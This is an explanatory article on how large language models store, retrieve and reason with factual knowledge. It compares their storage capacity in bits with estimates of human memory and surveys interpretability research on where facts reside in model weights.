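# AI systems and human memory: how well machines store and retrieve knowledge, where they fail, and what it says about general competence

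## What do storing, retrieving, reasoning and judgement mean for an AI system?

A large language model, the kind of computer program at the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and generates more text to follow it. When someone types a question, the program treats it as the opening of a document and adds a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Within a minute the same program can answer questions about pharmacology and Byzantine history, a range that hardly any person has. It can also get a simple question wrong in equally fluent prose. Words like "memory" and "knowing" come from talk about people and fit a program only loosely, so they need defining before we can ask whether wide knowledge in a machine is a sign of good reasoning or sound judgement.

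### How facts get into a model

The working part of a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The program converts the text so far into numbers and combines them with the parameters in a long calculation that produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete description of one family of models. The largest has about 379 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and its finished weights take up 758 gigabytes. The file contains only numbers, so nobody could look up an entry for aspirin in it.

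Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting those numbers. The model predicts each next token in a passage of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The largest K2 model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and its developers credit this stage with most of its knowledge. The model learns facts as a by-product, without anyone entering them one by one. If many pages contain a sentence about grapefruit juice and statins, parameters that make the end of that sentence probable reduce the prediction error. The model learns common mistakes in the same way. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) stresses that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

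A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it might produce an answer or five more questions, since web pages contain both. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use examples and rewards to shape the model into an assistant. With examples, the model trains on demonstrations of good replies. With rewards, it attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team added a stage between pretraining and post-training, with the same prediction task as pretraining but more carefully chosen text. The team then used rewards to train five specialised versions of its largest model and merged them. One version specialised in search, another in scientific reasoning, and another in following instructions "with abstention", which means declining to answer or saying "I don't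 know". The model therefore got most of its knowledge at one stage and its practice in withholding answers at another, which is some reason to doubt that the two improve together.

Once the developers release a model, its parameters normally stay as they are. A conversation uses them without changing them.

### Three places an answer can come from

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, such as the answer to a question about a drug. Tests of this knowledge are called closed-book, after exams that students take without notes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without outside tools.

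The answer can also come from the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the question, the earlier conversation, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. The largest K2 model began pretraining on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, and its developers later lengthened the window in steps to 512,000, enough for several novels. If a doctor pastes in a drug's leaflet, the model can copy a drug interaction from it even if that interaction isn't stored in the model's weights. The model loses access to the leaflet when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves it and adds it to the context window again.

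The remaining place is an outside source that the system searches. The model writes a query, software runs it against the web or a private collection, and the results go into the context window like any other text. Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents and putting them in the context window so that the model can answer from them. An open-book test is one that allows search or supplies documents.

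A warning about two drugs can look the same on the screen whether it came from the model's weights, a pasted leaflet or a page the system just fetched. A doctor can check it against the leaflet or the page, but has nothing comparable to check if it came from the weights. Many answers mix these sources, since a model needs its weights even to make sense of the leaflet.

Sometimes the fact is in none of these places, or the model fails to retrieve it, but the model still generates a sentence in the form of an answer. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who has written for OpenAI on the subject, and got three different titles, all wrong. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly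 the same definition, "confident, plausible falsehoods". Some critics object to the word because language models don't see or hear anything, but it is the one in general use. It applies to the statement, whatever caused the error. An abstention is never a hallucination, even when the model holds the fact, so OpenAI counts abstentions separately from errors when a question has a single right answer.

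### One doctor's question

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether clarithromycin, an antibiotic, is safe for a patient with a chest infection who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The textbook answer is no, because clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. The simvastatin then builds up in the blood and can damage the muscles.

A model has stored a fact if the fact is present in its weights, whether or not anyone ever asks about it. In practice, the sign of storage is that the model completes the fact correctly in a passage like the ones it learned from.

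Retrieval, or recall, is producing the fact in answer to the doctor's question, however the doctor words it. A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues devised tests that separate whether a model has stored a fact, which they call encoding, from whether it can recall it.

If the patient instead takes a newly approved drug that no training text mentions together with clarithromycin, the model has no interaction to retrieve. But suppose the doctor pastes in the new drug's label, which lists CYP3A4 as the enzyme that clears it. The model can combine this with what it has stored about clarithromycin and conclude that the antibiotic will raise the level of the new drug. This is reasoning, because the model arrives at a conclusion that was not on record. The reasoning still depended on retrieval, since one premise came from the context window and the other from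 the weights.

Judgement is deciding what matters, which source to trust, and when to act, ask or stop, where no stored answer settles the question. A rise in the drug's level may be harmless for a patient on a five-day course, or dangerous for one with weak kidneys. The doctor might pause the drug for a week or choose another antibiotic. If the label and a post on a patients' forum disagree, the model has to decide which deserves more trust. It may also do better to ask for the dose before it answers.

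A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. It might recite the simvastatin interaction correctly but miss that the same mechanism applies to the new drug. Or it might work out the mechanism and then alarm the doctor about a rise too small to have any effect.

How much work a model has to do before it counts as reasoning is open to dispute. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard, defining reasoning as a search that starts from the concepts in the question and moves through intermediate ones until it reaches a connection to the answer. Formally, each step turns the previous state into a new one, s<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t−1</sub>), and the process halts at the first state that passes a test. It is a search, rather than just a procedure with several steps, because the choice of each step and the number of steps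 depend on what the earlier ones found.

A single run of the calculation inside a model has a fixed depth, so Nwadike and colleagues argue that it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate text before its answer, because each token goes back into the context window and later tokens can build on it. This text is called thinking, or inference-time reasoning. By the search standard, the inference about the new drug is a borderline case, because it combines two premises in one step and a model might manage it without intermediate text. It still seems right to call it reasoning, since the model had to derive the conclusion.

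### What psychology and philosophy add

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell made a related distinction, dividing adult mental capacity into fluid and crystallised ability. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes his definitions. Fluid ability is a general power to perceive relations between things, whether or not they are familiar. Crystallised ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field", which were originally built up through fluid ability but no longer need fresh insight.

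Brown concludes from the letters of Cattell and Donald Hebb that Cattell took over and renamed one of Hebb's ideas. Hebb had tested people after brain surgery. One patient, who had an operation on the right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests and below average on maze and block tests. In people without such injuries these abilities tend to go together, which is partly why knowledgeable people get credit for being clever.

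John Horn, a former student of Cattell's who developed the theory with him, used a puzzle to illustrate the difference between crystallised and fluid ability. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who remembers school algebra can use crystallised ability, writing x for the number of one-legged patients to get x + ½(100 − x) × 2 = 100. A child without algebra might use fluid ability to notice that the two-legged patients, half with two shoes and half with none, average one shoe each, just like the one-legged patients.

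Crystallised ability corresponds only roughly to storage, and fluid ability only roughly to reasoning, because models learn methods such as algebra in training as well as facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of modular addition, in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. A network can learn a general procedure for such sums during training and apply it afterwards. This is crystallised understanding of a principle, and it doesn't show whether the same system can discover a new principle on the spot.

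*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the modern form of the theory, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, to score AI systems on ten abilities worth ten points each. From GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025, the score for general knowledge rose from 8 to 9, while the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7. A knowledge score alone would have missed most of what changed. The label "long-term memory storage" is confusing because in this scheme it means the ability to keep learning new information. A model whose weights store many facts can still score zero on it, as both systems did.

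Judgement does not clearly fit either half of Cattell's pair, and philosophy is a better guide to it. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that someone can be "as well-informed as you please and still be a fool". A clever chess-player could teach a stupid opponent every rule and maxim of the game, and the opponent might memorise and recite them all but still play badly. He probably would not think of the relevant maxim when he needed it, and if he did, he might not see that it was the right one or how to apply it. A further rule about when to use the first would raise the same problem, because he would have to know how to apply that rule too.

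The same regress applies to the doctor's assistant. Its developers could add the rule that weak kidneys raise the risk of muscle damage, then a rule for how weak is too weak, then one for patients for whom the usual kidney test is inaccurate. At some point the system has to apply a rule to a patient, and another rule can't do that for it. Ryle thought the same was true of reasoning, because knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it to infer some facts from others, not just recite it. On his account, storage and retrieval are part of knowing that, while reasoning and judgement are both knowing how. Some later philosophers hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Even if Ryle is right, his argument shows only that storing truths does not guarantee the skill of using them, and a system may well have both.

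### Why a right answer does not reveal its route

Besides algebra and insight, a model could use memory to solve Horn's puzzle. The puzzle dates from 1969, and a model whose training text included it could recall the answer, "100".

Some questions clearly require recall, and others clearly require reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues cite a multiple-choice item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question. They contrast it with an item about a study in which a preschool programme improved the children's later schooling. The item asks for the flaw in concluding that the programme would help all children, which requires testing each proposed flaw against the argument. But what a question requires can also depend on the model's training. A model trained on three school arithmetic problems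 may have to reason through the fourth, while one trained on 10,000 may complete the next by following a familiar pattern. If the test question itself was in the training text, exact recall is enough.

One way to tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out is to change the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic of this test for arithmetic problems that models sometimes answered correctly with no written working. After a small edit that changes the meaning, a model that relies on memory should tend to give the old answer, while a model that works the problem out should give a new one. If a rewording keeps the meaning, reasoning should still succeed but memory may fail. If the number of patients in Horn's hospital is changed to 60, the correct answer is 60, and a reply of "100" would be good evidence of recall.

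Rewording the question is the weaker half of the test. Nwadike and colleagues describe a category between exact memorisation and reasoning, which they call comprehension, where learned associations still hold when a question is paraphrased, without any step-by-step work. Much ordinary recall of facts is of this kind. For factual questions, even changing the meaning can mislead, because the new question may have its own stored answer. If the question names atorvastatin, another statin, instead of simvastatin, the model may recall that interaction as well.

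Tests of memory have the opposite problem, since a model can sometimes infer a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore switched thinking off when they tested whether a fact was in the weights. With thinking on, models correctly answered some questions about facts that the test had not found. This was fairly uncommon, and the researchers acknowledge that their test may have missed some facts in the weights.

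## How much can a model store, compared with a person?

Storage is the easiest of these abilities to measure because information theory provides a unit for it, the bit. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> n bits, so learning someone's birth month provides about 3.6 bits. Psychologists have used bits to estimate how much people remember, and computer scientists now use them to measure how much a model stores in its weights. Their methods are similar but measure slightly different things.

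### What a person takes in over a lifetime

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research used people's performance on memory tests to estimate how much an adult holds in long-term memory. Earlier estimates had started from the brain's hardware, for example by counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that Landauer treated memory as a kind of telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He collected experiments, his own and other people's, in which subjects read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, so even a vague memory helped. In many of the experiments a second group took the same test without having seen the material, and Landauer subtracted their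 score to remove what an intelligent person could have guessed. He converted the remainder into bits and divided by the time spent learning. The result was close to two bits a second, whatever the material.

The subjects had already had some time to forget, so this is the rate at which they retained information, not just noticed it. Two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to 2.9 billion bits. Landauer estimated "functional capacity" to be on the order of a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that he tried several methods, including one based on how many dictionary words Stanford students knew, and that all gave the same order of magnitude. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate to within a factor of ten.

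Turning a test score into bits requires an assumption about how memory works. For pictures, Landauer assumed that the mind files each one under a random code and makes a mistake when two pictures get the same code. The better people do on a large set of pictures, the longer the codes must be. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues, 2017) describes how this model applies to an experiment in which adults saw 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. Shown one of these next to a new kind of object, they chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Under the model, that score implies 13.8 bits per picture, or 4.6 bits per second of viewing, which is about twice Landauer's rate.

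Even this estimate may be too low. The Psychologist reports that the subjects were still right 87% of the time when the alternative was the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet with its door open. The researchers said they had only raised the lower bound on visual memory, because a harder test might have revealed more detail.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) approach the question by estimating how fast information can get into or out of a person. A good typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. The record holder at memorising binary digits took in 1,467 of them in five minutes, about five bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards was 12.74 seconds, and since a deck has about 2<sup>226</sup>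 possible orders, that is 18 bits a second. Some activities in their table are faster, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, but they use ten as a round number for human behaviour in general.

This sets a ceiling on what anyone could learn on purpose. A hundred years is 3.2 billion seconds, so a person who learned ten bits a second for a century, without sleeping or forgetting, would acquire about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or just under four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a card champion, although the champion's actual 18 bits a second would give seven gigabytes. Landauer's estimate is about a thirtieth of the ceiling, which seems reasonable because people sleep and forget most of what they see.

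One objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal without our noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens had learned that edges come in a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, which is only about two bits of information (log<sub>2</sub>(180/40)). Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how the brain could absorb a large amount of information this way. But the kittens learned one simple regularity, and it isn't clear how much this tells us about learning to ride a bicycle. It would be safer to treat the four gigabytes as a ceiling on deliberate learning only.

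### What a parameter holds

Nobody knows how many bits of fact ordinary training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. A program gave each person a random name, date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and wrote these up as a short biography. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so each person's details contain about 47 bits, plus a few for the name. (The biographies also gave a city of work, but this added no bits because the employer determined it.) None of these details can be guessed, so a model that gets them right must have stored them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on these biographies, for up to 20 million people, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

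After training on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varying words, the models held about two bits per parameter. This was true of large and small models, deep and shallow ones, and several designs. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about one bit. Rounding each parameter to an 8-bit number after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Many of today's largest models are divided into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. A model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time, yet it stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

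Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens instead of text. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which meant a sequence of 64 contained 704 bits. They increased the number of sequences until the total a model memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because training may miss the best possible setting of the parameters, but longer training added little. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

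Neither figure holds in every experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small models that memorised random answers to four-token sums. In all three experiments, though, a model with twice as many parameters stores about twice as much.

### Is the relationship really linear?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues challenged this in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Basareh and colleagues asked how wide a one-layer transformer has to be to memorise a given number of facts without error. Each fact was a random triple with the same structure as "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned the training far more heavily than earlier researchers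 had, and trained the model on each fact up to 40,000 times.

As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width needed rose only from about 3 to about 19. The researchers' best fit for the width d needed for N facts was d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09. The parameters inside the layer grow with the square of the width, so on this formula a model could hold far more facts for a modest increase in size. However, when the researchers tuned only the two settings that earlier studies had tuned, the parameters needed grew faster than the number of facts.

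However, this parameter count leaves out the model's embedding table, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own row of numbers. In these experiments each invented entity was a token, so new entities meant new rows. At the largest size, the table contained 99% of all the parameters. The other 4,617 could not have held the 49,920 facts by themselves, because even at 32 bits each they can store less than 150,000 bits, and the facts take up about 700,000.

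An entity has three facts, each a choice among 16,640 possible answers and therefore worth 14 bits. The entity's row of 19 numbers thus stores 42 bits, or about 2.2 bits per number. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all the larger sets of facts, and the figure was levelling off. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a very similar figure by a different method. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reaches a compatible result mathematically, for layers with weights set by a construction instead of by training. Storing F facts in these layers takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best that information theory allows. If the number of possible answers grows along with the number of facts, each fact is worth about log F bits, so the number of bits per parameter is again fixed.

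So the new result leaves the total about the same, at least for now. It does show that the layers themselves need surprisingly few parameters when every entity has its own row. Real models can't give every entity a row because their vocabulary is fixed, and most names take several tokens. Basareh and colleagues came closer to this case by holding the number of facts at 9,216 and reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96. The width needed rose from 6 to 45, but they point out that this doesn't test whether the logarithmic law would hold with a fixed table.

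It is also unclear whether these results hold at larger scales. The models tested had widths below 50, while the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a width of 1,600. The logarithmic curve could be told apart from its main rival, a power law, only with sets of more than 6,240 facts, and nobody knows whether it continues past 50,000. The triples were also artificial and lacked the patterns found in real facts. When the researchers added some patterns, for instance by making a relation symmetric, as with siblings, the models needed less width. A model may therefore hold more real facts than its capacity in bits would suggest, because many of those facts partly follow from others.

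### A trillion parameters against a billion bits

At two bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters, between two and three times as many as the largest K2 model, has room for 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 250 gigabytes. This is 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person, and more than 60 times what someone could learn in a century of studying without sleep.

| Quantity | Bits | Multiple of Landauer's estimate |
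|---|---|---|
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 |
| Ten bits a second for 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 30 |
| A trillion parameters at 1 bit each | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1,000 |
| A trillion parameters at 2 bits each | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2,000 |
| A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3,600 |
| All the synapses in a brain, at 5 bits each | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 500,000 |

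The choice among the measured rates hardly matters here. Even at Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, the model's capacity would be almost 800 times Landauer's figure. At two bits per parameter, a model would need only 500 million parameters to match Landauer's figure, and that is very small by current standards. The extrapolation is a bigger worry, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times that size.

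A model may also store less than its capacity allows. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on clean facts, each repeated hundreds of times, whereas much of the web is repetitive or worthless, and a great many facts appear on only a handful of pages. When they mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a good source, reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A model must also use some of its parameters for grammar, programming and everything else it learns besides facts.

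It is hard to say how much knowledge models actually store. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model that had learned all of that and nothing else would hold at most 14 times Landauer's figure, far short of 2,000 times. Large models train on much more than Wikipedia and textbooks, so the true ratio may well be higher than 14. There is enough material to fill a model. Memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, according to a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) repeats. Basareh and colleagues think that estimate is too high, because Lu and colleagues stopped training before their models were full. These figures also don't measure whether a model can produce a stored fact when asked.

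Landauer's number is an estimate of what a person's memory contains, not of its capacity. When L. Hunter objected to it in 1988, Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*. The nearest human equivalent to a model's capacity is in the last row of the table. Zheng and Meister multiply 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by about five bits each to get 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, which is 250 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter model. They consider this a vast overestimate of what a brain can use, because it assumes that every possible combination of connections would make a working brain. Even so, the person may come out ahead when capacities are compared, and the factor of 2,000 comes from comparing the model's capacity with what the person remembers.

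People don't seem to run out of room for long-term memories. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes long-term memory as essentially unlimited, or limited only by how much a person can encode in a lifetime. A model trained on random sequences does fill up, and Morris and colleagues measured the plateau it reaches. People are limited by how fast they can take information in. If a token is about four characters long and each character carries one bit, as in English, the largest K2 model's 15.1 trillion training tokens contain about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of text. At ten bits a second, a person would need about 190,000 years to take that in. The model's advantage in stored facts probably comes more from how much text it is trained on than from how efficiently it stores facts.

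The text is also a poor sample of what people remember. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that an adult's knowledge of English, from the sounds of words to their meanings, takes up 12.5 million bits, about 1% of Landauer's total. Much of the rest must concern faces, voices, rooms and routes, most of which nobody ever wrote down. Landauer's experiments covered pictures and music, so his estimate partly accounts for such memories, but only as far as the tests could detect them. It does not include physical skills. Merkle mentions that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person acquires in learning to ride a bicycle, and counting those bits could raise the human total by an unknown amount.

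## How does a model find a fact in its weights, and why does it sometimes fail to?

A model has no index of its facts. It computes each answer from the words of the question, so it may produce a fact in response to one question but not another. Researchers have worked out a good part of this computation for simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, mainly by interfering with a model while it runs and seeing how the answer changes.

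### From "Paris" to "France"

Suppose a model has to continue the text "Paris is the capital of". It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2. Every layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the token's list, so the list after layer ℓ is x<sub>ℓ</sub> = x<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + a<sub>ℓ</sub> + m<sub>ℓ</sub>, where a<sub>ℓ</sub> is the attention output and m<sub>ℓ</sub> the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token, "of", into probabilities for the next token. Information that depends on the word "Paris" can reach "of" only through attention.

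The feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers work as a memory of keys and values. Leaving out minor terms, a feed-forward layer computes FF(x) = f(xK<sup>T</sup>)V, where x is the list of numbers representing the token. Each row of K is a key, and multiplying it by x gives a score for how well the two match. The function f typically sets negative scores to zero. Each row of V is a value, and the layer adds up the values, weighted by the scores after f is applied. Unlike a dictionary, which returns one entry for each word, this memory allows partial matches and returns a blend of values.

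Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each one. Graduate students who examined these texts found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to military text ending in "base" or "bases". In the upper layers, a key's value sometimes predicted the word that came next in the key's best-matching text. This happened for at most 3.5% of the keys in a layer, compared with about 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. The original evidence was mostly about patterns of text, but it already suggested that the model combines many memories to produce a word.

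In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact enters the model's computation. They used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the prediction wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal list of numbers, for one token at one layer, to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that list carries information the answer depends on. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list, for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token,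 the contribution of the feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then tried to overwrite facts. They treated one of a feed-forward layer's matrices as a memory that turns keys into values. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they changed the matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" produced a new value, while its output for other keys changed as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This is good evidence that a feed-forward layer can hold a fact, but weaker evidence that the layer held the original fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues showed that they could also change a fact by editing weights outside the places the tracing had identified.

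That puzzle led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) to trace how information moves through the model instead, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 got right, and as many for a larger model, GPT-J, and blocked attention between chosen tokens at a few layers at a time. They describe recall in three steps, which for Paris would go as follows.

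1. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts enrich the list for "Paris" with many things associated with the city, France among them.
2. The words "is the capital of" pass the relation on to the final token.
3. In later layers, attention from the final token uses the relation to read "France" out of the enriched list for "Paris".

To check the enrichment step, the researchers converted the internal lists into words. In GPT-2, the list for "Iron Man" gave words including "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". By the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention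 to the other words had the greatest effect in earlier layers and lowered the probability by 35% to 45%.

The readout does more than copy the most prominent item. In 68% of cases, at least one attention layer's output had the right answer as its top word, even though that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own list. In 30% of these readouts in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) linked the subject to the answer. Attention therefore seems to store some facts as well as move them.

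### Does a fact have one place in the weights?

The idea that facts sit mainly in feed-forward layers is still influential. *MLPs are Hebbians* calls the evidence for it strong, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes locating knowledge as a standard first step in editing it. But the early experiments covered only a few models, mostly from the GPT family.

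Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated these experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models behaved as expected. In models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, restoring the early attention layers helped more than restoring the early feed-forward layers. But when the researchers cut the influence of those attention layers by Meng and colleagues' method, recall hardly suffered. They argued that this method leaves too much of the attention signal in place. When they instead set the layers' output to zero, the results again pointed to attention. They may be right, but their conclusion is not yet secure because it depends on the choice of test.

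A result for one larger Qwen model points back to the feed-forward layers. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons (each a key together with its value) that respond to one person or place, regardless of what follows the name in the prompt. For 99% of 200 popular subjects, the best candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. When they reversed and tripled the output of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found such a selective loss for 131 of the 200 subjects. They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the subject's neuron. For questions the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions then included a correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 2%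 when they switched on another subject's neuron.

Misspellings and foreign-language forms of a name usually activated the same neuron. The Obama neuron seems to help the model access what it has stored about him, which fits the enrichment step, but the neuron doesn't necessarily contain those facts. The effects were weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues tested. The researchers also tuned how strongly they activated the neuron separately for each subject, which may make the results look better than they are.

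*Darkness Visible* (2026) distinguishes access from storage more sharply. In 2022, Dai and colleagues had identified "knowledge neurons" that appeared to store particular facts. *Darkness Visible* repeated their method on 20 prompts and found that it picked out largely the same neurons each time, although the answers ranged from Berlin to Jupiter. Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. These neurons apparently direct the flow of information, and an answer can depend heavily on a neuron that does not store it. This is a fair objection to assuming that a neuron stores a fact because it influences the answer, but the test covered only 20 prompts and one layer, so it doesn't rule out storage elsewhere in the feed-forward parts of the model.

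We also shouldn't expect one neuron per fact. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that a model often holds more facts than it has neurons, so a single neuron must take part in several facts. One fact can also be spread over many neurons, each contributing a little.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that a model keeps its facts in a single store. A database gives the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" and to a multiple-choice version of the question because it looks up the same record for both. Elhelo and colleagues followed two open models through training and tested 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, gap-filling and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could produce a fact in one format should also do so in any other format it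 had broadly mastered, but the models failed to do this in about half of the testable cases.

They then searched four other models for sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. In a model with 7 billion parameters, switching off such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format, so the damage can't just be to the model's general ability to handle a format such as multiple choice. But the researchers designed their search to find sets that were as specific as possible, so the results show that format-specific sets exist but not how much of a fact the formats share.

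### Why a memorised fact may not come out

Whether a model can use a fact also depends on how the training text presented it. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to study what they call knowledge extraction. They trained a model on the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. When the training text had only one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies but failed most of the questions, and further practice with questions did not fix this. When the text had several biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, the model answered most of the questions correctly.

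The three-step account helps explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that after varied training, the model's internal numbers at a person's name already contained that person's details. After training on one fixed text, the details tended to appear only once the model had processed other parts of the biography. A question about where someone works supplies her name but not the preceding sentences about her birthplace and degree. The enrichment step then adds little, and the readout step has nothing to extract.

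Retrieval also depends on the direction of the question. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when the question gives B and asks for A. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues documented this in 2024 and named it the reversal curse.

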